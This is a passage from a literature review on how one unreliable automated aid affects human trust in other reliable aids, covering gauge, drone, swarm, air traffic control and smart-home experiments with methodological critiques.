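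Geels and colleagues described a four-gauge experiment at an aviation psychology symposium in 2011. It used the same reliability levels as Rice and Geels, also varied information and feedback, and led to the same conclusion. The two publications probably report the same data, so they are best counted as one experiment.

### Telling people how accurate the aids are

People might treat a good aid and a bad one alike simply because they don't know which is which. Rice and Geels tested this by varying how much participants knew about the aids' accuracy and how much feedback they got on their performance.

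Telling people how accurate each aid is saves them from having to learn it themselves, while feedback shows them their own mistakes as well as the aid's. Someone who reads gauges with 90% accuracy will disagree with a perfect aid on about one in ten of the readings they check. Without feedback, they may blame the aid for all of those disagreements.

Both kinds of help improved overall performance, but agreement rates still suggested a largely system-wide strategy. Rice and Geels found signs of that strategy in almost all of their conditions. So pull-down can't happen only because people don't know the aids' records.

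Performance could improve while dependence stayed system-wide because pull-down is a gap between conditions. Better performance on a perfect aid's gauge means more agreement with that aid, and agreement can rise in both conditions without closing the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that uninformed people agree with a perfect aid on 90% of readings in the all-reliable control and on 85% in the mixed condition. If information raises these rates to 97% and 92%, performance improves in both conditions and the gap is still five points.

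Some of the improvement might also come from the faulty aid's gauge, where an informed operator knows to look for missed failures. But Shaw says accuracy improved when people knew that the aids were perfectly reliable. If most of the improvement came in the control condition, where all the aids were reliable, telling people how reliable the aids were may even have widened the gap.

People who are told that an aid is perfect may still overrule it because they don't believe the figure, particularly after watching a similar aid fail. They may also find it easier to use one routine for all four gauges than to switch between checking and accepting. In that case, they could trust each aid according to its record but still treat all four alike. The agreement rates are therefore better evidence of system-wide dependence than of system-wide trust. Shaw's later drone experiment fits this distinction,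 since information helped people tell the drones apart more in their trust ratings than in their performance.

### Meyer's model with more than one aid

Rice and Geels's faulty aid made only misses. To find out whether the type of error matters, researchers turned to Meyer's distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on all-clears. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Meyer saw these as "somewhat independent responses" with different causes.

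In the strict version of the model, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. An ideal operator would also respond this way, because it is right to fully trust the all-clears of an aid that never misses a failure and the alarms of an aid that never raises a false one.

The worked example in the following table assumes that each aid makes 100 reports and that half of the readings are real failures. The last two rows combine the reports of eight aids, one of which is faulty.

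| Aid or group of aids | Alarms | Alarms that are correct | All-clears | All-clears that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect aid | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| One 70% aid that makes false alarms | 80 | 62.5% | 20 | 100% |
| One 70% aid that makes misses | 20 | 100% | 80 | 62.5% |
| Eight aids, one making false alarms | 430 | 93% | 370 | 100% |
| Eight aids, one making misses | 370 | 100% | 430 | 93% |

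Both faulty aids here are right 70% of the time. Each has one kind of report that is always correct, but the kind differs between the two.

The bottom rows apply to an operator who treats all eight aids as one but still distinguishes alarms from all-clears. If one aid makes false alarms, this operator should doubt every aid's alarms a little but keep accepting every aid's all-clears. If one aid makes misses, the operator should doubt the all-clears but keep accepting the alarms. So for false alarms to reduce reliance, the operator must merge the two kinds of report as well as the aids.

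People might well judge the automation as a whole to save effort. Tracking alarms and all-clears separately for eight aids means keeping sixteen records in mind instead of one.

### Eight gauges, one faulty aid

In the eight-gauge experiment, seven aids were always right and the eighth was either 70% or 100% reliable. When the eighth aid was faulty, it produced either false alarms or misses. Rice and colleagues say the sample was larger than in the earlier gauge studies, which allowed a more accurate estimate of the effect. Seven perfect aids also give more readings per participant for measuring pull-down.

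Tunstall and colleagues presented the same design at the 2013 aviation psychology symposium. Geels-Blair and Rice co-wrote both papers, so these too probably describe one experiment. Tunstall and colleagues found that false alarms and misses both caused contagion to the seven perfect aids, and that false alarms caused more than misses did, in both compliance and reliance.

The next table sets this result beside what each account would lead one to expect for the seven perfect aids.

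| Account | One aid makes false alarms | One aid makes misses |
|---|---|---|
| People trust each aid on its own record | No change | No change |
| People merge the aids but keep alarms and all-clears apart | Compliance falls | Reliance falls |
| People form one impression of all the automation | Both fall | Both fall |
| Result | Both fall | Less contagion on both measures |

The compliance result fits Meyer's model, which predicts that false alarms reduce compliance more than misses do. The reliance result contradicts the model, which predicts that misses do more damage to reliance because they make an all-clear untrustworthy. False alarms did more damage instead. Participants became less willing to accept an all-clear from an aid that had never been wrong, even though the only faulty aid had never given a wrong all-clear either.

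Since both measures fell, people were probably giving less weight to the aids' reports, at least if the researchers measured compliance and reliance by agreement with the aids. A general change in people's willingness to report failures would have moved the two measures in opposite directions. If false alarms made people cautious about reporting failures on any gauge, they would ignore more of the perfect aids' alarms but accept more of the all-clears, so measured compliance would fall and reliance would rise. If frequent alarms made failures seem common, people would report them more readily, so compliance would rise and reliance would fall.

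The numbers can also show how much contagion harms performance. A perfect aid is always right, so the ideal response is always to accept its report. An operator who ignores its alarm leaves a real failure unreported, and one who overrules its all-clear reports a failure that doesn't exist. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* describes a way to measure departures from the ideal response, by comparing a person's cut-off for reporting a problem with the best possible cut-off after each kind of report. This method would show whether people became too reluctant to accept the perfect aids' alarms, their all-clears or both.

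The unreliable aid was always the first of the eight, so participants should have found it easy to isolate. Someone who noticed a run of errors there could have checked that gauge and accepted the rest. Contagion occurred anyway, which is more striking than if the fault had moved around.

The faulty gauge's fixed position makes it hard to tell whether contagion weakens with distance. People are likely to inspect the adjacent gauge right after the faulty one, so any extra doubt about it could come from the order of inspection rather than from its position on the screen. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to vary the faulty gauge's position across participants.

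The eight-gauge result is stronger evidence than the two-gauge one, but Rice was an author of every gauge experiment described so far, and the tasks are similar. The experiments are good evidence that the effect recurs with this kind of display, but weaker evidence about displays in which the aids look different or do different jobs.

### Why false alarms might spread further

If people form one impression of all the automation, equally frequent false alarms and misses should do equal damage, so something else must explain why false alarms do more.

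One possible explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, because an operator has more reason to check the gauge after an alarm than after an all-clear. Suppose an operator checks 90% of alarms and 50% of all-clears, and that one faulty aid makes 30 false alarms in 100 reports while another makes 30 misses in 100. The operator will catch 27 of the false alarms but only 15 of the misses. If they assume every unchecked report was correct, the aid that makes false alarms will seem 73% reliable and the aid that makes misses 85% reliable, even though both are right 70% of the time. Thinking worse of the faulty aid would then make the operator think worse of the whole system.

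Work on single aids gives some support for this. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that dependence can change with how obvious an aid's errors are. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) says researchers have often found that false alarms damage trust and performance more than misses do. It also cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) in which false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust when both were easy to spot, as one would expect if visibility explained the difference.

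Experimenters can test the visibility explanation with several gauges by giving participants feedback after every reading, so that they learn about every miss as well as every false alarm. If the effects of false alarms still spread further across the gauges than the effects of misses, something other than visibility must be the cause.

Annoyance is another possible explanation, because a false alarm makes people do something unnecessary and an unnoticed miss doesn't. In Rice and colleagues' online surveys about imagined failures, people who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail also lost more trust in the devices that hadn't failed. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in that loss in the aircraft survey and 18% in the car survey. Age, gender, income and the other characteristics in the surveys did not predict the loss of trust.

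The connection is suggestive, but it may not show that bad feeling spreads from one device to another. Because Rice and colleagues measured each person's loss against the baseline group's average, someone who always gives automation low ratings would appear to have lost a lot of trust, even if the imagined failure didn't affect them. Ruling this out would require showing that negative feelings predict ratings less strongly in the group without a failure. The surveys also didn't compare false alarms with misses, so they can't explain the difference between the two.

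False alarms don't always do more harm than misses, even to trust in the aid that makes them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with an automated target recognition system that had either a high or a low false alarm rate but the same overall reliability. The researchers expected people to trust the version with more false alarms less, partly because those errors might stand out more. Trust did not differ between the two versions, although people who knew the false alarm rate trusted the system more than people who didn't.

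*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* states the opposite, that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses. The disagreement may come partly from the different consequences of errors in each setting. In pill dispensing, a false alarm might cause a brief interruption, whereas a miss could give a patient the wrong medicine. The train paper similarly notes that missing a person on the track can cause a collision, while a false alarm may only delay the train. Misses and false alarms on a simulated gauge don't differ in this way. False alarms may therefore reduce trust in the other aids more than misses do in laboratory monitoring, but not in work where a miss can kill someone.

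How often failures occur also matters. An aid whose only errors are misses can't be wrong more often than failures happen, so its reliability can fall to 70% only if at least 30% of readings are failures. In most real systems failures are far rarer. If one reading in 100 is a failure, an aid that never raises an alarm is useless but 99% reliable. An aid in such a system can fall to 70% reliability only by raising many false alarms. Comparing equally unreliable aids is a fair way to isolate the type of error, but outside the laboratory operators will seldom meet an aid that misses failures often enough to be only 70% reliable.

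Real aids also tend to make both kinds of error. The train paper cites a fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues (2024) in which an AI system sometimes missed a target and highlighted an unaffected area at the same time. Together, the two errors did more harm than the sum of what each did alone. If the same is true of trust in neighbouring aids, an aid that makes both errors could reduce that trust more than the separate results for false alarms and misses suggest.

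The eight-gauge result points to another drawback of the low alarm thresholds common in safety systems. When an aid is one of eight, the extra false alarms from a low threshold can also lead operators to ignore correct alarms on the other seven gauges. Whether the low threshold still prevents more missed failures than it causes depends on how much compliance with those alarms falls and how often real failures occur on the other gauges.

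## Supervising drones, displays and air traffic

Rice was an author of every gauge experiment, and the gauge task was very simple. A group at George Mason University tested the pull-down effect separately, with a task closer to real drone supervision. The results first appeared in Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. Shaw's final report to the US Air Force appears to describe the same experiment, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

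### Four drones, with and without information

In Shaw's simulator, targets appeared at random on a map and the drones flew to them without instructions. Recognition software labelled each target as enemy or friendly, and participants could check the label against a photograph. Shaw describes no second task like the tracking in Keller and Rice's experiment, so checking the photograph probably took participants a couple of seconds and interrupted little other work.

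The 161 students formed four groups, two with four perfect drones and two in which the first drone was right only 70% of the time. Shaw told one group of each kind how accurate the drones were and gave its members feedback after every response. The other two groups got neither. Each group with a faulty drone can therefore be compared with a group that had perfect drones and the same level of information. The comparison needs to match on information because information may change trust even when no drone is faulty. Shaw expected it to raise trust in all four drones when all four were perfect.

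Shaw gives the averages only in bar charts, so the results for the two mixed groups are directions without exact sizes.

| Measure | Mixed group without information | Mixed group with information |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings | About the same for all four drones | Closer to each drone's real accuracy |
| Correct identifications | Slightly lower than with information | Slightly higher, with a similar pattern across the drones |

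Without information, participants also checked the photographs about equally for every drone. Information clearly helped participants tell the drones apart in their ratings, but it helped their performance much less. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of the drones' accuracy may not be enough to remove system-wide trust.

Walliser and colleagues report that participants who had both a faulty drone and information identified fewer targets correctly, checked the software's labels more often and spent longer on the photographs. These participants also rated the other drones less trustworthy, although those drones were always right. The comparison is presumably with the informed group whose drones were all perfect. Shaw expected response times to follow the same pattern as the other measures, but the report gives no result for them.

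The two accounts seem to disagree. Shaw says information makes trust more component-specific, while Walliser and colleagues report pull-down in the group that had the information. Both can be right, because Shaw compares drones within a group and Walliser and colleagues apparently compare groups. The invented trust ratings in the next table show how this could happen.

| Participants | Any drone, all-reliable control | Perfect drones, mixed group | 70% drone, mixed group | Loss for the perfect drones | Pull-down ratio |
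|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without information | 70 | 68 | 68 | 2 | 1 |
| With information | 92 | 80 | 55 | 12 | 0.32 |

In this example, informed people's trust in the perfect and imperfect drones differs by 25 points, while uninformed people trust them equally. But the perfect drones lose six times as much trust among informed people, because information raised trust so much in the control group. Whether information reduces pull-down can therefore depend on whether one looks at the ratio or the raw loss.

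Shaw's comparison of performance has the same problem. Shaw treats the slightly higher accuracy of the informed mixed group as a sign of less pull-down, but that follows only if the information improved accuracy more in the mixed group than in the all-reliable control.

### What the uninformed students could have known

Uninformed participants who rated the drones equally may have merged four different records into one judgment, or they may never have found out which drone was unreliable. Without feedback, they could discover a mistake only by opening the photograph and reading it correctly.

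Someone who reads the photographs with 90% accuracy would disagree with a perfect drone on 10% of them and with the 70%-accurate drone on 34%. After ten photographs from each drone, that is about one disagreement with each perfect drone and three or four with the unreliable one. The difference is easy to miss because there is a 60% chance that at least one of the three perfect drones will have produced two or more disagreements by then. A participant who opened few photographs would have had almost no evidence of which drone was unreliable.

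Uninformed participants also had a fairly good reason to let one drone's errors lower their trust in the others. The four drones did the same job, apparently with the same recognition software, so a person who saw one make a mistake might sensibly doubt the rest. Informed participants knew that the other three drones were 100% accurate, and their feedback kept confirming it. Their lower trust in those three drones is therefore the more interesting result, and harder to explain as a sensible inference.

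Shaw gave the accuracy figures and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped. In the four-gauge task, too, participants kept using a largely system-wide strategy despite feedback and information about accuracy.

### Why informed people might still overrule a perfect drone

Lower accuracy with the perfect drones means that people looked at the photographs and then overruled correct labels.

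Whether that is reasonable depends on how accurate the person thinks the drone is. If the drone is right with probability *r*, the person reads photographs correctly with probability *a*, enemies and friends are equally common, and the two make unrelated mistakes, then when they disagree:

chance that the drone is right = *r*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*a*]

This is above one half whenever *r* is greater than *a*. A person who reads photographs with 90% accuracy and believes the drone is 95% accurate should side with the drone when they disagree, because it has a 68% chance of being right. If the person's estimate of the drone's accuracy falls to 85%, that chance drops to 39% and the person should overrule it. So a modest loss of trust can change every disputed decision if the estimate falls from just above the person's own accuracy to just below it, but a loss of the same size changes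 none if the estimate stays above.

This might explain why ratings and performance diverged. It can't fully explain the informed group, because someone who believes that a drone is 100% accurate should never overrule it, whatever the photograph seems to show. Those participants may have doubted the figure or fallen into the habit of judging every photograph for themselves, since looking took so little effort.

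If the accuracy result that Walliser and colleagues report covers all four drones together, however, accuracy would be lower in the mixed group even without any pull-down. With an equal number of targets for each drone, a person who accepted every label would score 100% in the control group and 92.5% in the mixed group. Likewise, the average amount of checking would rise even if people checked only the bad drone more closely. The trust result does not have this problem, because it explicitly concerns the drones that were always correct. Shaw's charts also show accuracy for each drone, and Shaw interprets them as showing that pull-down persisted in performance.

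The students had nothing obvious to lose by checking too much or too little. In another experiment in the same report, Shaw gave 30 people $50 each and told them they would lose either $10 or $40 if they performed badly. Each participant defended one zone against enemy aircraft while an automated partner defended another. People who could lose $40 stepped into the partner's zone more often than people who could lose $10, but they did not score significantly higher overall. Stepping in was a poor way to earn points, because destroying one of the more dangerous enemies in the partner's zone earned 30 points if the participant did it and 50 if the partner did.

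That experiment had only one partner, so it did not test pull-down directly. But it suggests that people take work back from automation more readily when mistakes have serious consequences. If so, operators may override reliable drones more often in real operations than in a low-stakes drone task. Professional training might have the opposite effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that US Air Force researchers and contractors have since studied trust in drones among fighter pilots.

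### Drones that look different

Shaw also asked whether people would judge drones more separately if they were of different kinds. Kluck, Kohn and colleagues, including Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, studied this question in *Stereotypical of Us to Stereotype Them* (2018) by making the four drones look different. They still found lower trust and compliance across the whole set.

This fits Ross's finding that robots of different types lost at least as much trust beside a bad partner as robots of the same type did. It also makes it less likely that appearance alone explains why the pasteurisation plant gave a different result. People there did not blame the other machinery for a faulty pump. If that were only because a pump and a valve look different, people should also have kept trusting reliable drones that looked different from the unreliable one. The drones all did the same job, so perhaps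 people judge aids that do the same work as a group, whatever they look like, and judge aids that do different work separately. But none of these experiments varied appearance and function independently, and the plant result comes from very few people.

Shaw adds that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the parts of a system function differently.

### Swarms, where the parts are hard to separate

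A robotic swarm is an extreme case of many machines doing the same work. Each robot follows simple rules based on what its nearest neighbours are doing, and the group's behaviour emerges from those rules. Several experiments have tested whether people trust a swarm less when some of its robots degrade. In an early one, *The Effects of Asset Degradation on Human Trust in Swarms* (2020), Capiola and colleagues showed people recordings of swarms searching for targets. The more robots had degraded, the less people intended to rely on the swarm. However, the viewers could not steer the swarms, and their pay did not depend on the swarms' performance.

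In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) had 23 people work with a simulated swarm of 256 robots that searched for targets. Each person completed six three-minute trials. One minute into each trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, and the participant could then change the swarm's direction once. Participants earned 10 cents for every target the swarm found.

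On a five-point scale, people rated the swarm's trustworthiness at 3.67 on average when 5% of the robots degraded and 3.09 when half did. Intention to rely on the swarm fell from 3.60 to 3.22. People also changed the swarm's direction sooner when half the robots had degraded, after an average of 14 seconds instead of 33, though this varied greatly from person to person. None of these differences was statistically significant.

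This is weak evidence that degradation has no effect. The COVID-19 pandemic cut data collection short, and Hamdan and colleagues calculate that the smallest effect they could reliably have detected was slightly larger than the one they observed for trustworthiness. The averages mostly moved in the expected direction. Every experimental trial also included degraded robots, and even the best trial had about 13.

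A later online experiment, reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024), did find an effect. The analysis controlled statistically for how many targets the swarm found, and people still intended to rely less on swarms with more degraded robots. They also thought such swarms held together less well and explored the terrain less efficiently. Capiola and colleagues take the results as support for system-wide trust.

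They do support the idea that visible faults reduce trust in a system by more than their effect on its results explains. But people rated the swarm as a whole, and pull-down is a loss of trust in the parts that still work. Someone who fully trusted every healthy robot and did not trust the degraded ones at all would also rate a half-degraded swarm lower. To measure pull-down, an experimenter would have to ask about the healthy robots separately, and it isn't clear that people could answer. Because the robots steer by their neighbours, a degraded robot might also send healthy ones off course, which would justify some loss of trust in the healthy ones.

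### Three displays and no all-reliable control

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) asked 96 people to monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Everyone did the task under both low and high workload while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment and detected about the same share of failures on each. With component-specific trust, they would have watched the 70% display most closely and only glanced occasionally at the 95% display, so they would have caught a smaller share of its rare failures. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people default to system-wide trust when they use several displays.

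If participants could have used those glances freely, splitting them evenly was an inefficient way to catch errors. If each display handled 100 events, the automation would make 30, 15 and 5 errors. An operator with time to check 100 events in total would catch about 17 errors by dividing the checks equally, but 30 by using them all on the 70% display. An operator shouldn't ignore the other two displays, but one who knew the three records should at least check the least reliable display more often than the others.

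But an even split may have causes other than trust. Participants may have needed to look at each display to learn what its automation was reporting. Regular scanning is also sensible for someone who doesn't yet know which display is worst, and the difference between 85% and 95% takes a long time to learn from experience. The results are consistent with merged trust, but also with participants not knowing that the displays differed.

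The larger problem is the lack of a control in which all the displays were reliable. Foroughi and colleagues had the same people watch three imperfect displays at once, so their comparison can't show how people would have treated the 95% display beside two equally reliable ones.

With such a control group, the total time participants spent watching the 95% display, including time taken from other duties, would be a better measure than how they divided their attention among the three displays. Participants looked at each of the three unequal displays about a third of the time, and people would probably do the same with three equally good ones. The division of attention could therefore be identical in the two groups even if the bad display had destroyed trust in the other two.

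Detection rates would also help, though here pull-down should improve them. The 95% display occasionally fails, and an operator made suspicious by an unreliable aid beside it should catch more of those failures than an operator in the control group. In the gauge and drone experiments, the reliable aids never erred, so extra suspicion could only do harm.

Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This supports the suggestion that false alarms on one gauge spread more distrust than misses because they are easier to notice. Participants also detected fewer failures overall, counting misses and false alarms together, when the workload was high. This supports the suspicion that busy operators may appear to treat several aids as one because they have no time to check them.

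### When one aid exposes another's failure

In all these experiments except those with swarms, each aid handled its own gauge, target or display. In air traffic control, two aids can work on the same problem, and one aid's performance can then change how people respond to the other without any change in trust.

Controllers look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless someone intervenes. A lower-degree automated aid highlights the aircraft in conflict and leaves the controller to separate them, while a higher-degree aid resolves the conflict itself. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave people one of these aids in a simulation. When the automation missed a conflict, people with the lower-degree aid resolved it faster than people with the higher-degree aid.

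Another 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control tested what happens when people have both aids. Its 192 participants used the highlighting aid, the resolving aid or both, and the automation failed only once. The table shows how many people missed that failure, compared with those who had only the resolving aid.

| Aids the participant had | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
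| Resolving aid only | The resolving aid | Baseline |
| Both aids | The resolving aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both aids | Both aids | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting aid only | The highlighting aid | 42 percentage points higher |

People whose highlighting worked noticed the resolving aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had no highlighting, because the two highlighted aircraft stayed on course towards each other, showing that nothing had resolved the conflict. When the highlighting failed as well, the conflict looked like ordinary traffic. The researchers suggest that participants had come to depend too much on the highlights to show them where to look.

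Noticing a missed conflict and resolving it quickly are different measures, which may explain why the result for people who had only the highlighting aid seems at odds with the faster responses that Griffiths and colleagues found for lower-degree automation. People who must resolve every conflict by hand may be quick once they see one.

These results don't show pull-down, because the automation failed only once and participants had no record of errors from which to learn distrust. The danger was also the opposite of pull-down, in which an unreliable gauge aid makes people check a good aid too much. Here, a highlighting aid that had always worked led people to check too little. This was over-reliance in the narrow sense, since people treated the absence of a highlight as an all-clear for the whole airspace.

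The experiment is still a useful warning about interpreting pull-down studies. When two aids work on the same conflict, a highlight that stays on is direct evidence that the resolving aid has failed, so an operator is right to doubt that aid at that moment. An error by one of two independent gauges gives no such reason to doubt the other. An experimenter who recorded only that people overrode one aid because of what another was doing could mistake good judgement for contagion.

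The figures also give a rough idea of when a highlighting aid is worth adding to a resolving aid. It lowers the chance of missing a failure by 8 percentage points if it works when the resolving aid fails, and raises it by 15 if it fails too. If *q* is the chance that it fails too, the addition helps on average as long as:

15*q* < 8(1 − *q*)

So *q* must be below about 35%. Two aids with separate sensors and software might easily meet this condition. But if both take their aircraft positions from the same faulty radar feed, they would often fail together, and the controller would then be worse off with the highlighting than with the resolving aid alone.

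## The smart home experiment in which trust in the reliable aids rose

In the drone studies, one inaccurate drone lowered trust in the accurate ones even when the four drones looked different from one another. Lopez and colleagues suspected that participants had noticed the differences but still thought of each machine as just another drone. They gave each part of a system its own name and voice so that the parts would seem like separate individuals. The abstract of *Trust Strategies in Consumer Multiple-Component Systems*, which announces a planned study of home automation, also suggests that names and voices might weaken the pull-down effect.

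Lopez and colleagues expected an unreliable aid to affect trust in the reliable aids if they all shared one voice, but not if each had its own. When the aids shared a voice, trust in the reliable ones rose rather than fell.

### One assistant or four

On each trial, students received a list of brightness levels for four rooms and set them in a mock phone app. They could move a slider for each room or have an assistant do it. For 41 of the 82 students, the app listed a single assistant that controlled all the lights. The other 41 saw four assistants, one per room, each with its own synthetic female voice.

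When the trial ended, the assistant said aloud whether it had set the lights correctly, and named the room. This meant participants didn't have to work out which aid had made a mistake, whereas in the gauge and drone tasks they often did. But an assistant reported only on jobs it had been given, so anyone who always used the sliders learned nothing about it. The assistant did not apologise for failures, because an apology might have repaired some trust.

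Participants rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100, first after the 12 trials in which every aid was perfect and again after the 48 trials in which the living-room aid was 60% reliable. The table gives the averages.

| Room | One voice, first rating | One voice, second rating | Four voices, first rating | Four voices, second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (unreliable) | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
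| Bedroom | 45.2 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Kitchen | 46.5 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| Dining room | 45.7 | 63.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

Trust in the living-room aid fell significantly in both groups. In the one-voice group, trust in the three reliable aids rose by an average of 19 points, and the rise was significant for each room. In the four-voice group, it fell by an average of 3 points, and no change was significant. If the first ratings serve as the control, the pull-down ratio is about −0.8 with one voice and 0.14 with four.

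The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Their ratings began almost equal and ended more than 20 points apart for every reliable room. Based on the published standard deviations, each of those gaps is between 2.5 and 3 standard errors. However, the same people rated all three rooms, so the three gaps are not independent evidence.

The finding that trust in the reliable aids held steady with four voices is less certain, because individual ratings varied widely. If each person's two ratings of the bedroom aid correlated at 0.5, which is a guess, the true average change could plausibly range from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 8. Trust in the robots in Ross's search task fell by about 0.6 points on a nine-point scale, equivalent to 7 or 8 points here, so this experiment could easily have missed a pull-down of that size.

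### How often people used the aids

The next table shows the share of trials on which participants handed each room to an assistant.

| Room | One voice, first 12 trials | One voice, next 48 trials | Four voices, first 12 trials | Four voices, next 48 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (unreliable) | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Bedroom | 35% | 51% | 38% | 35% |
| Kitchen | 34% | 52% | 36% | 35% |
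| Dining room | 34% | 50% | 35% | 34% |

Across both groups combined, people used the living-room aid less after it became unreliable and used the other three more. The number of voices did not significantly change this pattern (p = .295). Lopez and colleagues conclude that the voices affected trust but perhaps had less effect on behaviour.

The averages make that conclusion doubtful. All of the increase in use of the reliable aids came from the one-voice group, while the four-voice group used them slightly less than before. The trust ratings followed the same pattern. The test didn't establish that use depended on the number of voices, but that doesn't mean the groups behaved alike.

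Lopez and colleagues use the similarity in behaviour to rule out the explanation that one group had more experience of the aids. But going by the averages, people with one assistant gave it each reliable room about 24 times over the last 48 trials, compared with about 17 times for people with four. The extra successes may have raised their trust, or they may have used the assistant more because they already trusted it more. Each person gave only two ratings, so we can't tell which came first.

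### A rise fits neither simple theory

Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust because people changed their opinion of three aids whose reliability had not changed. That interpretation depends on their broad definition of system-wide trust, which counts a change in either direction. In their opening example, however, a driver with system-wide trust loses trust in a car's other automated features when its cruise control fails. The one-voice group did not lose trust in the reliable aids, so it showed no pull-down effect.

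The ratings of the four rooms spread apart, which fits neither account. Under component-specific trust, the ratings of the three reliable rooms should have stayed where they were, and under merged trust, all four should have moved together. The one-voice group distinguished more sharply between the reliable rooms and the unreliable living room. Its first ratings of the four rooms were within 2 points of one another, but by the end it rated the living room 44 points below the average of the others. In the four-voice group, the final gap was 18 points.

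This pattern would result from a contrast effect, in which people track each aid's performance separately but judge it by comparison with the others. Lopez and colleagues cite Ross as a precedent, but it is a weak one because the rise in trust in the good student in that study was not statistically significant.

Lopez and colleagues also suggest that humanlike features may explain why trust rose here when it fell in earlier experiments. Their own results count against this, because trust rose only with the single assistant, even though four assistants with separate voices resemble a team of people more closely.

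A single voice might also help because an assistant that reports its failures in the living room may be more believable when it reports success in the bedroom, though the experiment didn't test this. In the four-voice version, the three good assistants never had a failure to report, so they had no chance to earn credibility this way.

People with four assistants kept their trust in each aid separate, but they still trusted the reliable aids too little. The bedroom, kitchen and dining-room aids never failed, yet these people's final trust rating for them was about 42 out of 100, compared with 65 among people with one assistant. A designer who wanted people to make good use of the reliable aids would prefer the one-voice result, although Lopez and colleagues present the four voices as the successful design.

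### What familiarity could explain

Lopez and colleagues think it less likely that people in the one-voice group were just learning how good the reliable aids were, because trust in those aids changed when another aid became unreliable. But the fault began at the same point for everyone, and people also gained most of their experience in the second stretch. Before the first rating, the average participant had used each room's aid only about four times. About 20 more successes would be a good reason to trust an aid more, whatever happened in the living room.

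Familiarity alone can't easily explain why trust rose in only one group, but it could have hidden a fall in the other. Suppose that, if nothing had gone wrong, growing familiarity would have raised trust in the reliable aids by the same amount in both groups. Subtracting that amount from the observed change leaves the effect of the faulty aid. The table does this for four possible amounts.

| Rise from familiarity alone | Effect of the faulty aid with one voice | Effect of the faulty aid with four voices |
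|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +19 | −3 |
| 10 points | +9 | −13 |
| 19 points | 0 | −22 |
| 30 points | −11 | −33 |

If familiarity added nothing to trust, the faulty aid caused contrast with one voice and had almost no effect with four. If familiarity added 19 points, the faulty aid had no effect on its neighbours with one voice and caused a large pull-down with four, the reverse of what Lopez and colleagues predicted. If familiarity added 30 points, there was pull-down in both groups. To distinguish between these cases, the experiment needed two more groups, one for each version of the app, whose aids stayed perfect for all 60 trials. Lopez and colleagues propose a study that keeps reliability constant over a long period.

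Even the assumption of equal familiarity may be wrong. Someone with a single assistant can treat its successes in every room as evidence that it is reliable, so they may come to trust it faster than someone who has to get to know four.

The first trust ratings are also strangely low, averaging about 46 out of 100 after 12 trials without an error. The question was how much people had trusted the automation "in this scenario", so someone who had set the lights by hand may have given a low number simply because they hadn't relied on it. The standard deviations are around 35, larger than if answers had been spread evenly over the whole scale, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. Ratings near the bottom could rise a lot but could hardly fall, which makes pull-down harder to detect.

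### Freedom to do the job by hand

Lopez and colleagues offer another reason why trust in the good aids didn't fall. Participants had a lot of decisional freedom, meaning flexibility in how they used the automated system. Lopez and colleagues take this concept from Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, *Trust in Automation*. They cite Lopez and Pak's 2020 review, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?*, for the observation that experiments supporting system-wide trust tended to give people little such freedom. Those experiments often set time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. People under that much pressure may feel they have to depend on the automation completely, and so have no real opportunity to treat one aid differently from another.

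The smart home task had no time pressure and no penalty for mistakes. Participants rated their confidence in doing it without the aids at 92 out of 100 after the first stretch and 93 after the second. They mostly used the aids on half the trials or fewer. They handed a job to an assistant and then did it themselves on fewer than one trial in ten.

These figures show that participants were free to do without the aids, but not that this freedom prevented pull-down. Testing this would require some participants to do the same task with less freedom. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because being forced to depend on every aid would explain why people treat a good aid and a bad one alike, but not why they would depend less on the good one.

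Earlier experiments give the freedom explanation mixed support. Operators of the pasteurisation plants could switch between automatic and manual control, and their distrust of the pump did not spread to the independent machinery. Rice and Geels's participants could overrule the aids, since they had no second task and could read all four gauges themselves, but a faulty aid still affected how they used the others. Perhaps the freedom that matters is being able to switch an aid off, not just overrule it.

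Practice could also explain the plant results. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies of trust in several aids ran over multiple days (two by Lee and Moray, and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan), and that these are among the few that found component-specific trust. Long practice can't explain the smart home result, because participants used the system for less than an hour.

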